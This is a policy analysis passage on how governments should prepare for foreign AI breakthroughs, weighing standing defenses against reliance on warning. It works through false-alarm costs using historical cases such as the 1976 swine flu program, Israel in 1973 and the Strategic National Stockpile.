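Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply similar thinking to a wider range of AI crises in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, arguing that governments should spend less effort ranking threats by likelihood and more working out what they would need to be able to do in many different emergencies. Tim Watson, a cybersecurity professor, gives a related reason in the UK Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks*: a country that prepares too closely for the dangers on its list can become worse at handling others.

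Mengesha and colleagues begin with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. They describe each kind using three questions, each with two possible answers. For cyberattacks, they ask whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many actors have the capability, and whether the AI acts by itself or waits for human approval. That gives eight combinations for each kind of crisis, and they looked for a scenario to fit each one.

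The grid is meant to keep the scenarios varied. Planners who list the dangers already on their minds tend to list similar ones. For example, 12 of the 15 scenarios in an older American planning set involved terrorism. A full grid would contain 32 scenarios, and the team's library has about 28.

The team then lists 65 capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing an AI model already in use. For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions. Does the crisis call for the capability? Could a competent government put it together in time without special preparation? Would the response fail without it? The rater also scores its effectiveness and its harmful side effects, each from 1 to 3.

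For a planner deciding what can wait for a warning, the most important question is whether a government could improvise the capability in time.

A government can then apply any of five decision rules to the same ratings:

| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It is useful and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis and has no severe side effects |
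| Do-no-harm | It is useful and costs the government only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It is useful and nothing else can replace it |
| Worst-case | It is useful and irreplaceable in a crisis that threatens human survival |

Two of the names can mislead. The no-regret rule leaves out the price, so a capability can pass it without being a no-regret measure, which has to pay for itself. The paper elsewhere calls the load-bearing rule "minimax," but it is unrelated to minimax regret.

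So far the team has tried the method on only 13 of the 65 capabilities, rating each at most twice, and it treats the results as illustrative. Mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries both ranked near the top under most rules. Under the decisive-only rule, however, containing a deployed model ranked first, counting in 32% of scenarios, while mobilizing institutions counted in only 4%.

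Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if most rules keep producing similar rankings, a government could act before settling how much risk it will accept. But some of the agreement comes from how they wrote the rules. Four of the five accept any capability that is at least partly effective, and the ranking changed when the team raised the effectiveness threshold.

Raters judged that governments would usually need to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions can handle more of the response. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a government that bought half of them might get almost no protection. The single number s in the formula for standing defense doesn't show that the first few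 billion dollars might prevent very little.

The team acknowledges that the ratings cannot determine how to divide a budget, since they include no prices or guidance on when to invest. A planner could use them to make a shortlist, then narrow it with the cost formulas. The team recommends two steps that should cost little: naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis, and checking that officials already have working contacts with AI companies and allied governments.

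### What the formulas leave out

The formulas assume that the rival does not adapt to the government's choice. At p = 5%, standing defense costs $14.0 billion. If the defenses discourage one attack in five, p drops to 4% and the cost falls to $12.4 billion. If the rival finds a way around them, so that they prevent 40% of the damage instead of 60%, the cost rises to $18.0 billion. If the rival hid its program better and cut the hit rate from 50% to 30%, relying on warning would cost $17.7 billion instead of $15.0 billion. The planner should therefore repeat the calculation with the rival's most likely response to each option.

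The formulas also assume that the breakthrough is the government's only emergency. Coyne, Bassi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Strategic surprise in the 21st century* that ranking risks by probability and consequence hides how they combine. Russia combined military force, cyberattacks and pressure on energy supplies when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. A surge needs the same officials and engineers as other crises. If a second crisis halved the effect of every surge in the example, warning would cost $11.8 billion at p = 3%, $1 billion more than standing defense.

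Benefits in ordinary years are easier to include. If the defenses save $2 billion a year by preventing crime and accidents, their net cost is $4 billion, and the range where warning is cheapest shrinks to between 1.3% and 2.1%. If they save more than about $2.8 billion, warning is never the cheapest option. The planner should likewise subtract the value of collection's diplomatic and other uses from K. It is worth adjusting for the defenses' savings early, because evidence about ordinary cybercrime is much better than evidence about foreign breakthroughs.

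Some losses have no agreed price. A planner can estimate the cost of closed hospitals, but not the cost of losing a war or of people permanently losing control over AI. Official scales can hide how much worse some disasters are than others. In the British scale that Hilton described, the top level began at 1,000 deaths or £10 billion of economic damage, so a disaster forty times as expensive got the same score. Leaving unpriced losses out of the calculation would count them as zero, and giving them an infinite price would justify any defense with the slightest chance of working. The planner does better to report them separately and let elected leaders judge them.

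Even when losses can be priced, the option that is cheaper on average may not be the better choice. At p = 3%, warning costs an average of $1.1 billion a year less than standing defense. But half of all threats arrive without a usable warning, so a government that relies on warning has a 1.5% chance each year of losing the full $400 billion, or about 14% over ten years. If standing defenses reliably prevent 60% of the damage, they limit the loss to $160 billion. The extra $1.1 billion a year is then like an insurance premium, and a government that could not easily recover from a $400 billion loss might sensibly pay it.

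Stephenson finds the same tension in the weather example. An owner who wants the lowest average cost should accept false alarms on about 8% of safe nights. To limit the damage in a very bad month, the owner should accept them on 23%. By Stephenson's formula, the higher rate raises the average cost from about $8,100 to $9,900, which is almost the cost of never protecting the trees, but the owner catches about three-quarters of the freezes instead of just under half.

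## Counting the cost of false alarms

An orchard owner who protects the trees on a mild night loses only $1,000. The owner will be just as willing to act the next night, and the weather does not react. A government that responds to a foreign AI breakthrough that hasn't happened may be worse off in three ways. It pays for the response. Officials and the public may then be slower to act on the next warning, which could be true. The rival may also notice the response and react to it. The formula for relying on warning includes only the first of these.

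### A vaccine for an epidemic that never came

In February 1976, laboratories found a new influenza virus in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the 1918 virus, and blood tests showed that it had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insiders' account of what followed. Sencer ran the government's Center for Disease Control (CDC) at the time.

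People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus. Manufacturers had just enough time to make a vaccine before winter, but they grew it in fertilized eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, which would have stopped production for months. A memo to the health secretary argued that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness." President Ford agreed, and Congress paid for a program to vaccinate everyone.

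The program had a budget of $137 million and vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. The epidemic never came, and Edwin Kilbourne, the virologist whose laboratory produced the vaccine strain, writes in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* that nobody found a case outside Fort Dix in the following months. Doctors found Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, about seven times as often among vaccinated people, according to the preliminary figures in *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the excess at one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 people. Officials stopped the program in December, and Sencer lost his job in February.

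Sencer and Millar still think the decision was defensible. On money alone they have a good case. If the vaccine could have prevented $10 billion of harm in a pandemic, the $137 million program was worth buying as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 1.4%. But the tradeoff in the memo was between needless spending and needless illness, and the program caused both. A planner should therefore weigh the harm a surge might do as well as the money it would take. For example, emergency software repairs can crash hospital equipment, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024.

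The program also damaged public confidence, a harm not included in its $137 million cost. Newspapers had reported the cost as $1.9 billion, the size of the whole spending bill that contained the program's funding, and the public went on believing a figure 14 times too high. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* describes a lasting effect on people's willingness to be vaccinated.

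### Israel's call-ups of 1973

In 1973 Israel relied unusually heavily on warning. Reservists made up 80 percent of its army, and it planned for intelligence officers to give at least two days' notice of an attack so the reservists could reach the front. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, military intelligence had promised in writing that five or six days' notice was much more likely.

In April 1973 Ashraf Marwan, a spy for Israel who was close to Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, reported that war would begin in mid-May. Israeli military intelligence thought this very unlikely, but the army called up some reserves and moved units forward, and no attack came.

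Historians still disagree about whether this was a false alarm. QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) says that Sadat did intend to attack in May but postponed the war because Syria asked for more time. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), which draws on minutes of Israeli meetings, disputes most of the usual story, arguing that Israeli leaders never thought war was imminent that spring and that the army called up the reservists for an Independence Day parade. If the first account is right, the warning was correct, and the response looked wasted only because Egypt postponed the attack.

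Either way, the episode made the next warning easier to dismiss. By October 3 Syria had 850 tanks forward near the Golan Heights, up from 250 in the spring. A senior intelligence officer reminded the prime minister, Golda Meir, that his branch had been right in May, and again called the risk of war low. She thanked him for calming her. Marwan's final warning reached Israel about ten hours before Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6, and most of the reservists were still at home.

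The war killed 2,656 Israelis. The finance minister put its cost at $6.6 billion, according to JTA's *Sapir Presents Record Budget of $8.4 B*. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, admitted in JTA's *Elazar Defends Army's Conduct of War* that calling up the reserves 24 or 48 hours earlier would have changed the course of the war. Leaving aside the lives lost, suppose an earlier call-up would have saved only a tenth of the money, or $660 million. If each call-up cost $50 million, Israel could have ordered 13 of them, 12 needlessly, and still spent less than it saved. At $10 million each, it could have ordered 66 and broken even.

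The May episode was only one cause of the mistake. Brookings mainly blames Israeli officials' fixed belief that the Arab states would not start a war they expected to lose, but the episode made that belief harder to challenge. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had said there would be no war and seemed to have been right. QOSHE reports that afterward neither Elazar nor the defense minister would readily question his judgment. A false alarm can therefore do harm by giving more influence to the person who dismissed it, even if nobody is tired of warnings.

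A rival can also produce false alarms on purpose. Sadat had repeatedly threatened war over two years, and CIA (2012) notes that analysts could reasonably read his later threats as bargaining. Egypt then disguised its final preparations as a military exercise. An AI company could do something similar with a few press releases, announcing breakthroughs until foreign analysts stopped paying attention.

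After an alarm passes, an agency should check whether the threat was absent or only postponed. When the Egyptian exercise ended in May 1973, much of the artillery and the bridging equipment for crossing the Suez Canal stayed near the front. Officials who stopped looking into the alarm because no war had started missed that this equipment was still there.

### Tornado warnings and the "cry wolf" effect

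Tornado warnings offer many more cases. In 2008 three out of four American tornado warnings were false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) examines whether false alarms lead to more deaths and injuries. It uses a regression model of tornado casualties between 1986 and 2004 to compare places with different shares of false warnings, holding other factors constant. Where the false-alarm share was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation between places, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher. Simmons and Sutter estimate that a fall in the national share during the period reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

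Those effects are large, and earlier researchers had found little evidence of any. But casualty figures cannot show what people were thinking, and later survey evidence raises doubts about the usual explanation, that residents keep track of false alarms and lose trust in warnings. People disagree widely about what a false alarm is, and a county's actual false alarm rate does not predict the rate its residents perceive, though it does predict how they respond to warnings. So the effect on behavior may be real but the usual explanation wrong, or some other difference between counties may account for part of the effect.

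A planner shouldn't apply these percentages to AI. Households in tornado country may hear many warnings, while a cabinet might face one serious AI alarm in several years and remember it vividly. Under the cost formula, relying on warning in the 3% case would cost $10.4 billion a year instead of $9.7 billion if past false alarms led officials to ignore one warning in five.

### When the response is an attack

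A country has little reason to react when a rival repairs its own software, but it would certainly react to sabotage, the basis of a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025).

Their plan for mutual assured AI malfunction, which Mazarr opposes, borrows from nuclear deterrence. If only one state controlled superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, it might be able to dominate every other state. States know this, so they watch their rivals' progress. If one makes a bid for dominance, the others sabotage its project, perhaps by secretly spoiling the training of its model or, in the extreme, by destroying its data centers. Every government can foresee this response, which should deter it from trying.

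Deterrence of this kind works only if each side can tell how close the other is. Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives four reasons to doubt that they can:

- Chips and data centers are a poor guide to progress, because a better algorithm may matter as much.
- Progress may come in bursts that are over before spies can report them.
- The work may be spread across many laboratories and sites.
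- Spying is itself provocative, since a rival cannot easily distinguish an agent who is monitoring its progress from one who is stealing its methods.

In Arnold's example, Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is really preparing a national cloud computing service. American sabotage would hit a harmless project, and China might retaliate. Each side could also strike first because it fears the other is about to make this mistake.

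In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They conclude that threats of sabotage are likely anyway and that the task is to make them more stable. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, agrees that states will not stay passive but finds MAIM's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions whether a great power could identify the critical threshold in time.

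Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right about the motive to attack. But a strong motive makes poor evidence more dangerous, because officials who fear permanent defeat will act on less evidence. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

A mistaken attack does more harm than an unnecessary software patch, and is harder to reverse. Suppose American officials wrongly believe that a Chinese laboratory has a powerful new hacking model. If they order hospitals to patch their software early, the work requires overtime and an occasional patch breaks something, but the patches still keep criminals out, and engineers can reverse the bad ones. If officials sabotage the laboratory instead, they gain nothing and cannot undo it. China may retaliate, and will probably find and close the route the saboteurs used, which American spies may also have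 relied on for information.

The running example gives a sense of scale. Suppose the government sabotages the rival after every warning, and one mistaken attack in ten leads to a conflict that costs $1 trillion. The yearly chance of a false alarm is 9.7%, so this adds

0.097 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 9.7,

or $9.7 billion a year. That doubles the cost of relying on warning. Supporters of the proposal would answer that a successful threat never has to be carried out. But the rival will believe the threat only if the government seems ready to act on the evidence it is likely to have, and much of that evidence will be ambiguous.

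### How many false alarms a warning strategy can stand

Even without sabotage, false alarms can change which option is cheapest. In the 3% case, with a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year without a real threat, relying on warning costs $9.7 billion a year, and standing defense costs $10.8 billion. If the chance of a false alarm rises to 30% and nothing else changes, the cost of relying on warning becomes

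1 + (0.015 + 0.291) × 8 + 7.8 = 11.2.

Standing defense is now cheaper. The two options cost the same when the false-alarm rate is about 24%.

At a 30% false-alarm rate, the government would launch a surge roughly every three years, and 19 out of 20 would be needless. A government without standing defenses should still launch each one, because the chance of a real threat after a warning would be 4.9%, and a surge is worth its price when that chance is above 2.9%. But few officials would keep their jobs through a series of needless $8 billion emergencies, so a planner who expects that many false alarms should also expect officials to stop responding.

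An agency can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before it issues a warning, but it will then miss more real threats, because the same signs can have innocent or dangerous causes. A foreign laboratory that stops publishing may have made a secret breakthrough, or it may have nothing to publish. If analysts issue a warning whenever a laboratory stops publishing, they will catch more breakthroughs but also flag more laboratories that have just had a bad year.

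These invented thresholds show how the trade-off could work at p = 3%:

| Evidence needed for a warning | Hit rate | Yearly chance of a false alarm | False alarms per real warning | Cost of relying on warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 25% | 2% | 2.6 | $11.1 billion |
| Strong, as in the example | 50% | 10% | 6.5 | **$9.7 billion** |
| Moderate | 65% | 30% | 15 | $10.0 billion |
| Weak | 75% | 60% | 26 | $11.5 billion |

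The agency with the fewest false alarms is one of the most expensive, because it misses three threats out of four. The moderate threshold has the same 30% false-alarm rate that made warning cost $11.2 billion above, but it costs only $10.0 billion because the extra alarms bring extra hits. A planner who sees false alarms increase should check whether hits are increasing too.

At p = 3%, one more percentage point of false alarms costs about $78 million a year, slightly less than the $82 million that one more point of hit rate saves. Lowering the threshold therefore saves money as long as hits rise about as fast as false alarms. If p is 1%, hits have to rise nearly three times as fast, and if it is 5%, about half as fast is enough. Simmons and Sutter found a similar balance for tornadoes, where false alarms raised casualties about as much as longer warning times reduced them. This suggests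 that forecasters could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

Only better evidence improves both rates at once. This is another reason to pay people who can tell a real breakthrough from a boast, since part of their value lies in preventing false alarms. According to Small Wars Journal, conveying that "Today is not the day" was one of the most important functions of American intelligence during tense periods of the Cold War.

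### Responding in steps

A government can also make each false alarm cheaper by starting with small steps that it can reverse. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, suggests four questions to ask before acting on a warning. Will others see the response? Can the government reverse it? Does it create commitments that are hard to unwind? Does it close off other options before anyone understands what is happening? The commentary is about military crises, where extra surveillance can look like preparation for a strike, but its first two questions also help to sort responses to an AI warning:

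| Response | Would the rival notice? | Can the government undo it? | Main cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling in more analysts and model testers | Probably not | Yes | Overtime |
| Repairing software early | Perhaps, but with little reason to object | Mostly | Overtime and some broken systems |
| Taking public services offline | Yes | Within hours or days | Lost services and public trust |
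| Putting military forces on alert | Yes | Yes, though the rival may already have reacted | Pay, fuel and the rival's own alert |
| Sabotaging a data center | Yes | No | Retaliation |

Spending the $8 billion surge in two steps can reduce the cost of false alarms. Suppose the government spends $1 billion as soon as a warning arrives, and the other $7 billion only if further evidence supports it. Suppose also that waiting lets the government identify four out of five false alarms, but makes the response too late for one real threat in ten. With a 30% false-alarm rate, relying on warning then costs $10.0 billion a year instead of $11.2 billion, and is again cheaper than standing defense. With a 10% rate, the saving is only about $100 million. If waiting makes the response too late for more than about three real threats in ten, standing defense is cheaper even at the 30% rate.

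In 1976, one member of the vaccine advisory committee proposed making the swine flu vaccine and storing it. The government would still have had to pay for the vaccine without delay because of the roosters, but it would have avoided the cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Kilbourne and most of the committee disagreed because they feared that the disease would spread faster than health workers could vaccinate people. Their objection was serious, since even a determined campaign took ten weeks to reach about a fifth of the population.

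Israel tried small steps in 1973, with mixed results. In late September, after a warning from King Hussein of Jordan, the defense minister sent part of an armored brigade to the Golan Heights, and the rest followed on October 5. The brigade doubled the number of Israeli tanks there and, in Brookings' judgment, saved that front. Elazar also put the regular army on high alert on October 5, although his intelligence chief thought war extremely unlikely. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* credits him with a clear approach to risk but finds the step far too small, partly because he and the defense minister had overestimated how well the regular army could hold out until the reserves arrived. A small first step helps only if it provides enough protection until the second can be taken.

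### False beliefs behind standing defenses

A government can also waste money on standing defenses by building them against a threat that does not exist. Suppose no rival in the running example ever achieves the breakthrough. Standing defenses then waste $6 billion a year, minus whatever they save on crime and accidents. Relying on warning wastes $1.8 billion a year if false alarms occur in 10% of years, and $3.4 billion if they occur in 30%. Warning is more wasteful than standing defenses only if false alarms occur in more than 62% of years.

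Waste on a standing defense is also harder to notice. The swine flu program ended within months because officials feared that the vaccine was causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, and no epidemic had appeared to justify the risk. A standing defense against a foreign weapon may have no side effect that forces a review, and people may take a year without an attack as proof that it works. A false belief about the threat can then last until somebody finds a way to check it, as happened with the missile gap.

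A false belief can also make a standing defense too small. In October 1973, Israel had 450 soldiers in 16 small forts along the Suez Canal, facing five Egyptian infantry divisions. A force that small was reasonable if the reserves would have several days to arrive. For each defense against a specific threat, officials should therefore write down what they believe about the rival and how much warning they are counting on. An analyst who learns that either belief is wrong can then tell the budget office which defense to cut or enlarge.

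## Counting the cost of keeping defenses ready

A standing defense can also become too small without anybody deciding to cut it. In the running example, $6 billion a year prevents 60% of the damage, but only if the defense stays as good as it was when new. Drugs and masks expire. People who know how to run the system retire or take better jobs. If nobody rehearses the plan, its contact list goes out of date. The attacker may also change, and the resulting loss of protection is the hardest to notice because the stockpile looks the same as before.

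### A half-life for defenses

The half-life, a term from physics, gives a simple way to include this loss in the cost formulas. If a defense loses half its effectiveness every T months, then after t months without renewal

R(t) = R₀ · 2^(−t/T),

where R₀ is its effectiveness just after the last renewal. With T = 18 months, 63% remains after one year, 40% after two and 25% after three.

Eighteen months is an illustrative figure, like the others in the example. Suppose the government keeps paying the $6 billion, which covers salaries, rent and storage, but renews nothing. After a year the defense prevents 38% of the loss instead of 60%, and at p = 5% its cost in billions of dollars is

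6 + 0.05 × (1 − 0.38) × 400 = 18.4.

| Time since renewal | Share of the loss prevented | Yearly cost of standing defense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | $14.0 billion |
| 1 year | 0.38 | $18.4 billion |
| 2 years | 0.24 | $21.2 billion |
| 3 years | 0.15 | $23.0 billion |

Relying on warning costs $15.0 billion at the same probability, so standing defense stops being the cheapest option a little over two months after the last renewal. After 18 months it costs more than the $20.0 billion cost of doing nothing. Renewing it at the end of the first year would prevent about $3.6 billion of expected damage in the second year alone, so the government should renew it if renewal costs less than that.

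Real losses are less smooth than those in the formula. A drug may be usable until its expiry date and officially unusable the next day, and a team can suddenly lose its only expert. The half-life is best treated as an average over many parts.

### Masks and ventilators

The US government's Strategic National Stockpile holds drugs and medical equipment for emergencies. During the 2009 flu pandemic, its managers shipped out most of its N95 respirators, fitted masks that block most airborne particles. The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished* gives the number as 85 million, while the figures in CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year* add up to 98.5 million. The government never fully replaced them. In February 2020 the stockpile held 12 million unexpired N95s, according to the Federation of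 American Scientists' *Much-needed supplies for responding to COVID-19 remain limited*. Officials estimated that a severe outbreak would require 3.5 billion, so there was about one mask for every 290 needed.

Replacing the 2009 masks would have been cheap. The New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020) gives a pre-pandemic price of about 85 cents each, or $72 million to $84 million for all of them. Even buying them twice over the decade, because masks expire, would have averaged less than $17 million a year. The stockpile's budget was about $600 million a year, according to The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020).

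The stockpile's managers had not bought masks because they put lifesaving drugs first. Nobody could buy those drugs quickly in an emergency, whereas masks were normally on sale everywhere. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office of Inspector General, explains that the managers' budget had also stayed roughly flat since 2002 while Congress gave them more to do. Another office bought new vaccines and antidotes, which the stockpile had to store and replace when they expired, so each new purchase left less money for replacing older stock.

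This reasoning was weak because hospitals and states also kept few masks, for the same reason, and in 2020 they all tried to buy at once. A planner who leaves an item to the market should ask whether it would still be for sale when everyone wanted it.

The ventilators had a different problem, which was a lapse in maintenance. Their maintenance contract ran out in late summer 2019. A company that lost the next contract, worth $38 million, protested the award, and the winner did not start work until late January 2020. There were still 2,109 unusable ventilators on April 1. California reported that 170 of the ventilators it received were broken, though federal officials said only the external batteries were at fault. The New York Times could not establish whether the faults predated the gap between contracts, but no one was likely to find them while maintenance was stopped.

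Planning had lapsed too. The interagency group that reviewed the stockpile each year did not meet from 2018 to 2020, so managers were still buying supplies based on a review of the 2016 stockpile. The reviewers had assumed that the next pandemic would be influenza, which doctors could recognize from symptoms, so the government had made no plans for mass testing. But people without symptoms spread the coronavirus, and fresh supplies of everything on the old list would not have made up for the lack of testing plans.

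The stockpile still delivered its supplies well. Staff delivered about 90% of the relevant inventory, most of it in three shipments within two weeks in March 2020. But there was far too little to deliver, so readiness is hard to sum up in one number. Once Congress provided emergency money, the stock recovered quickly, though not in time for the spring, when hospitals had needed it. By late November the warehouses held 142 million N95s and 153,000 ventilators, according to WHYY's *A revamped Strategic National Stockpile still can't match the pandemic's latest surge*.

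### Nuclear tests on three years' notice

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, but since 1993 it has officially aimed to be able to do so underground within 24 to 36 months of a president's order. This surge measure is unusually informative because the government wrote down a response time and auditors went to Nevada to check it.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration's Test Readiness Program* (2002) found that the Nevada Test Site and its contractors had lost nearly half of their test-experienced staff in five years. At least 36 of 209 key posts had nobody to fill them. Much of the equipment was still in shrink-wrap, and many pieces had not been tested since 1992. The planned budget was $10 million a year, but the site estimated in its own study that it needed $5 million more.

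The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons program, wanted to shorten the goal to 18 months. In 2003 a House committee replied that the agency should first show it could meet the existing goal, in a passage reprinted by the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Congress did provide more money, and the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Test Readiness* (2011) describes a solid 24-month capability by 2006. Some of the improvement came from Unicorn, an underground experiment that produced no nuclear explosion but was laid out more like a real test than earlier experiments were. It revealed many problems.

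The improvement did not last. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of Test Readiness at the Nevada Test Site* (2009) found that the site could not fill 34 of 183 key posts. Of the 122 people qualified for the others, 30 had never taken part in a test. The contractor estimated that the required safety studies would take nearly four years, longer than the three-year limit for the whole job. Spending had averaged $15.7 million a year, against the $17.5 million that NNSA thought necessary. Funding had peaked in 2006, so the final years were leaner than the average suggests.

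Nuclear test readiness has had no separate budget since fiscal year 2010. The National Nuclear Security Administration pays for it through other programs, including a research account for which it requested $4.2 billion in fiscal 2026, so the request no longer shows what readiness costs. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) reports that the goal is still to be able to test within 24 to 36 months. That timeline has barely changed in 30 years, partly because the goal has become less demanding. It originally called for a test with full scientific instruments, but a 2022 directive calls for one with limited instruments within 36 months and assumes that officials will have overcome any legal barriers.

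Letting this capability run down may have been the right choice. Scientists became much better at checking weapons with computers and laboratory experiments, and the 2009 auditors made no recommendations because a test seemed very unlikely. But in October 2025 President Trump suggested that testing might resume. That month Scheber (2025), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, called for a survey of the remaining capability. Anyone who was 30 at the last test is now 64. A government can sensibly let a defense lapse, but it then has to plan without that defense.

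### Why AI defenses may age faster

Nuclear test staff had a half-life of about five years. Some AI defenses probably have one of months.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* explains the difficulty by comparing the pace of defense programs with the pace of the science available to an attacker. Planners relied on the two keeping roughly in step. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that pace, predictions would not have matched the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s, but AlphaFold reached it in 2020. A planner who used the old trend to estimate how long a biological defense would last would have been wrong by half a century. Meanwhile, even a modest change to an American nuclear warhead typically takes a decade.

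How fast a defense ages depends on what makes it work:

- Some defenses work because attackers cannot afford a capable model. If the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it halves about every five months, and so might the protection.
- Safeguards that make an American model refuse dangerous requests matter less once a downloadable model can do the same task without them. At the recent lag, that takes three to seven months.
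- Encryption can fail all at once, if somebody finds a weakness in the algorithm.
- Offline backups and manual controls age slowly, because they work the same way whichever model the attacker used.

A budget spent mostly on the last kind would have a half-life much longer than 18 months, which is another reason to favor recovery over prevention.

Tests of what models can do also become less useful over time. A test is *saturated* when the best models all score so well that their scores no longer distinguish them. A fairly good model and one that could break into a central bank might get nearly the same score on a saturated hacking test. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Solaiman, 2026) reports that nearly half of 60 language model tests were saturated, and that older tests were more likely to be. Tests that experts had put together lasted longer, but keeping the questions secret made no difference.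 Secrecy can still stop developers from training on the answers, but it doesn't make the questions harder. Money for renewing tests should therefore go first to experts who can write difficult questions.

Some tests that no longer distinguish between AI models need only better scoring. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) rescored eight tests of AI agents and found that much of the problem came from marking each attempt as a pass or a fail. When Hu reran one of the tests, models that had tied on passes differed more than tenfold on a quantity that pass/fail scoring ignored. An agency could make this kind of repair in a few weeks. Building new tests is harder. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes that developers know much more about raising scores than anyone knows about building a meaningful test for the strongest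 models.

The people who run the tests can leave too. CISA has lost nearly 1,000 staff, and although that figure doesn't show how many were AI specialists, a team as small as the US testing center's can lose its experience with little turnover. If one person in five leaves each year, about half of the original team is left after three years. The center can fill the posts at the same salary, but the new staff will have to gain the same experience.

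### Finding the decay

An inventory records what an agency has bought, so it can look adequate long after the defense has stopped working. In Nevada, the 2009 auditors found damaged and unusable equipment on the contractor's list of available assets. Similarly, the staff list assigned 46 of the 122 qualified people to more than one post. The 2002 auditors found too few mentors in NNSA's mentor program, and many of the retirees in its reserve corps had not been involved since they retired. The contractor's main evidence of readiness was a computer-simulated test based on the staff, equipment and safety rules of 1992.

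The cheapest way to check equipment is to switch some of it on. If one ventilator in six were faulty, an inspector who spent an afternoon trying 20 at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one faulty machine. An agency can check backup files the same way, by picking a few hospitals at random and timing them as they restore last week's records.

People are harder to sample, so drills matter. Surprise drills measure readiness most fairly, but announced ones are still useful practice. A planner needs both, and should keep the surprise drills small enough that they don't disrupt patient care or shut off anyone's power.

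A drill helps only if there is time to act on the results. In August 2019 HHS ran Crimson Contagion, a four-day exercise with many states and federal agencies. It correctly predicted that the country would run short of protective equipment and that foreign suppliers would keep theirs at home. HHS issued the report five months later, in January 2020, the month of the first American COVID-19 cases. That left little time to fix the problems, so a planner should set a deadline for the report and reserve some money for repairs before the drill begins.

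Repeating the same check also gives an estimate of the half-life. Turning the formula around,

T = t / log₂(R₀ / R(t)).

Suppose a security filter stops 90% of test attacks in January and 72% in July. Then T = 6 / log₂(90/72), or about 19 months. This estimate is valid only if the testers build July's attacks with the best models available in July. If they rerun January's attacks, the filter will probably stop 90% again and appear as effective as before.

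Someone other than the managers should check whether the defenses are ready. In both 2002 and 2009, NNSA expressed confidence that it could meet its deadline for conducting a nuclear test. No president has ordered one since, so we don't know whether it was right, but an outside auditor has less reason to assume that it was.

### Intelligence needs renewal too

Intelligence collection decays in much the same ways, and the losses are often sudden. A human source retires or gets caught, foreign readers lose access to a database like CNKI, or an analyst who has followed one Chinese laboratory for five years takes a job in industry.

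The rival can also make good instruments less useful. On September 30, 2026, the NNSA set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that the aim was to help detect decoupled tests, which China is alleged to conduct in secret. In a decoupled test, the weapon explodes inside a large cavity, which muffles the shock that reaches distant sensors. The sensors may work perfectly, but their operators still need to learn what a muffled test looks like. Analysts of foreign AI likewise have to learn what to look for whenever developers find a new way to train models.

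Comparing a neglected defense, at $18.4 billion, with well-maintained intelligence, at $15.0 billion, is therefore unfair. If the hit rate also has an 18-month half-life, it falls from 50% to about 31% after a year without renewal, and relying on warning costs $17.5 billion. The emergency measures can decay too, as the Nevada audits showed. If they lose effectiveness at the same rate, the cost rises to $19.1 billion, more than that of the neglected standing defense. In the first year, neglect hurts a warning strategy twice, because it reduces both the chance of detecting the threat and the effectiveness of the surge. After two years without renewal, both strategies cost more than doing nothing.

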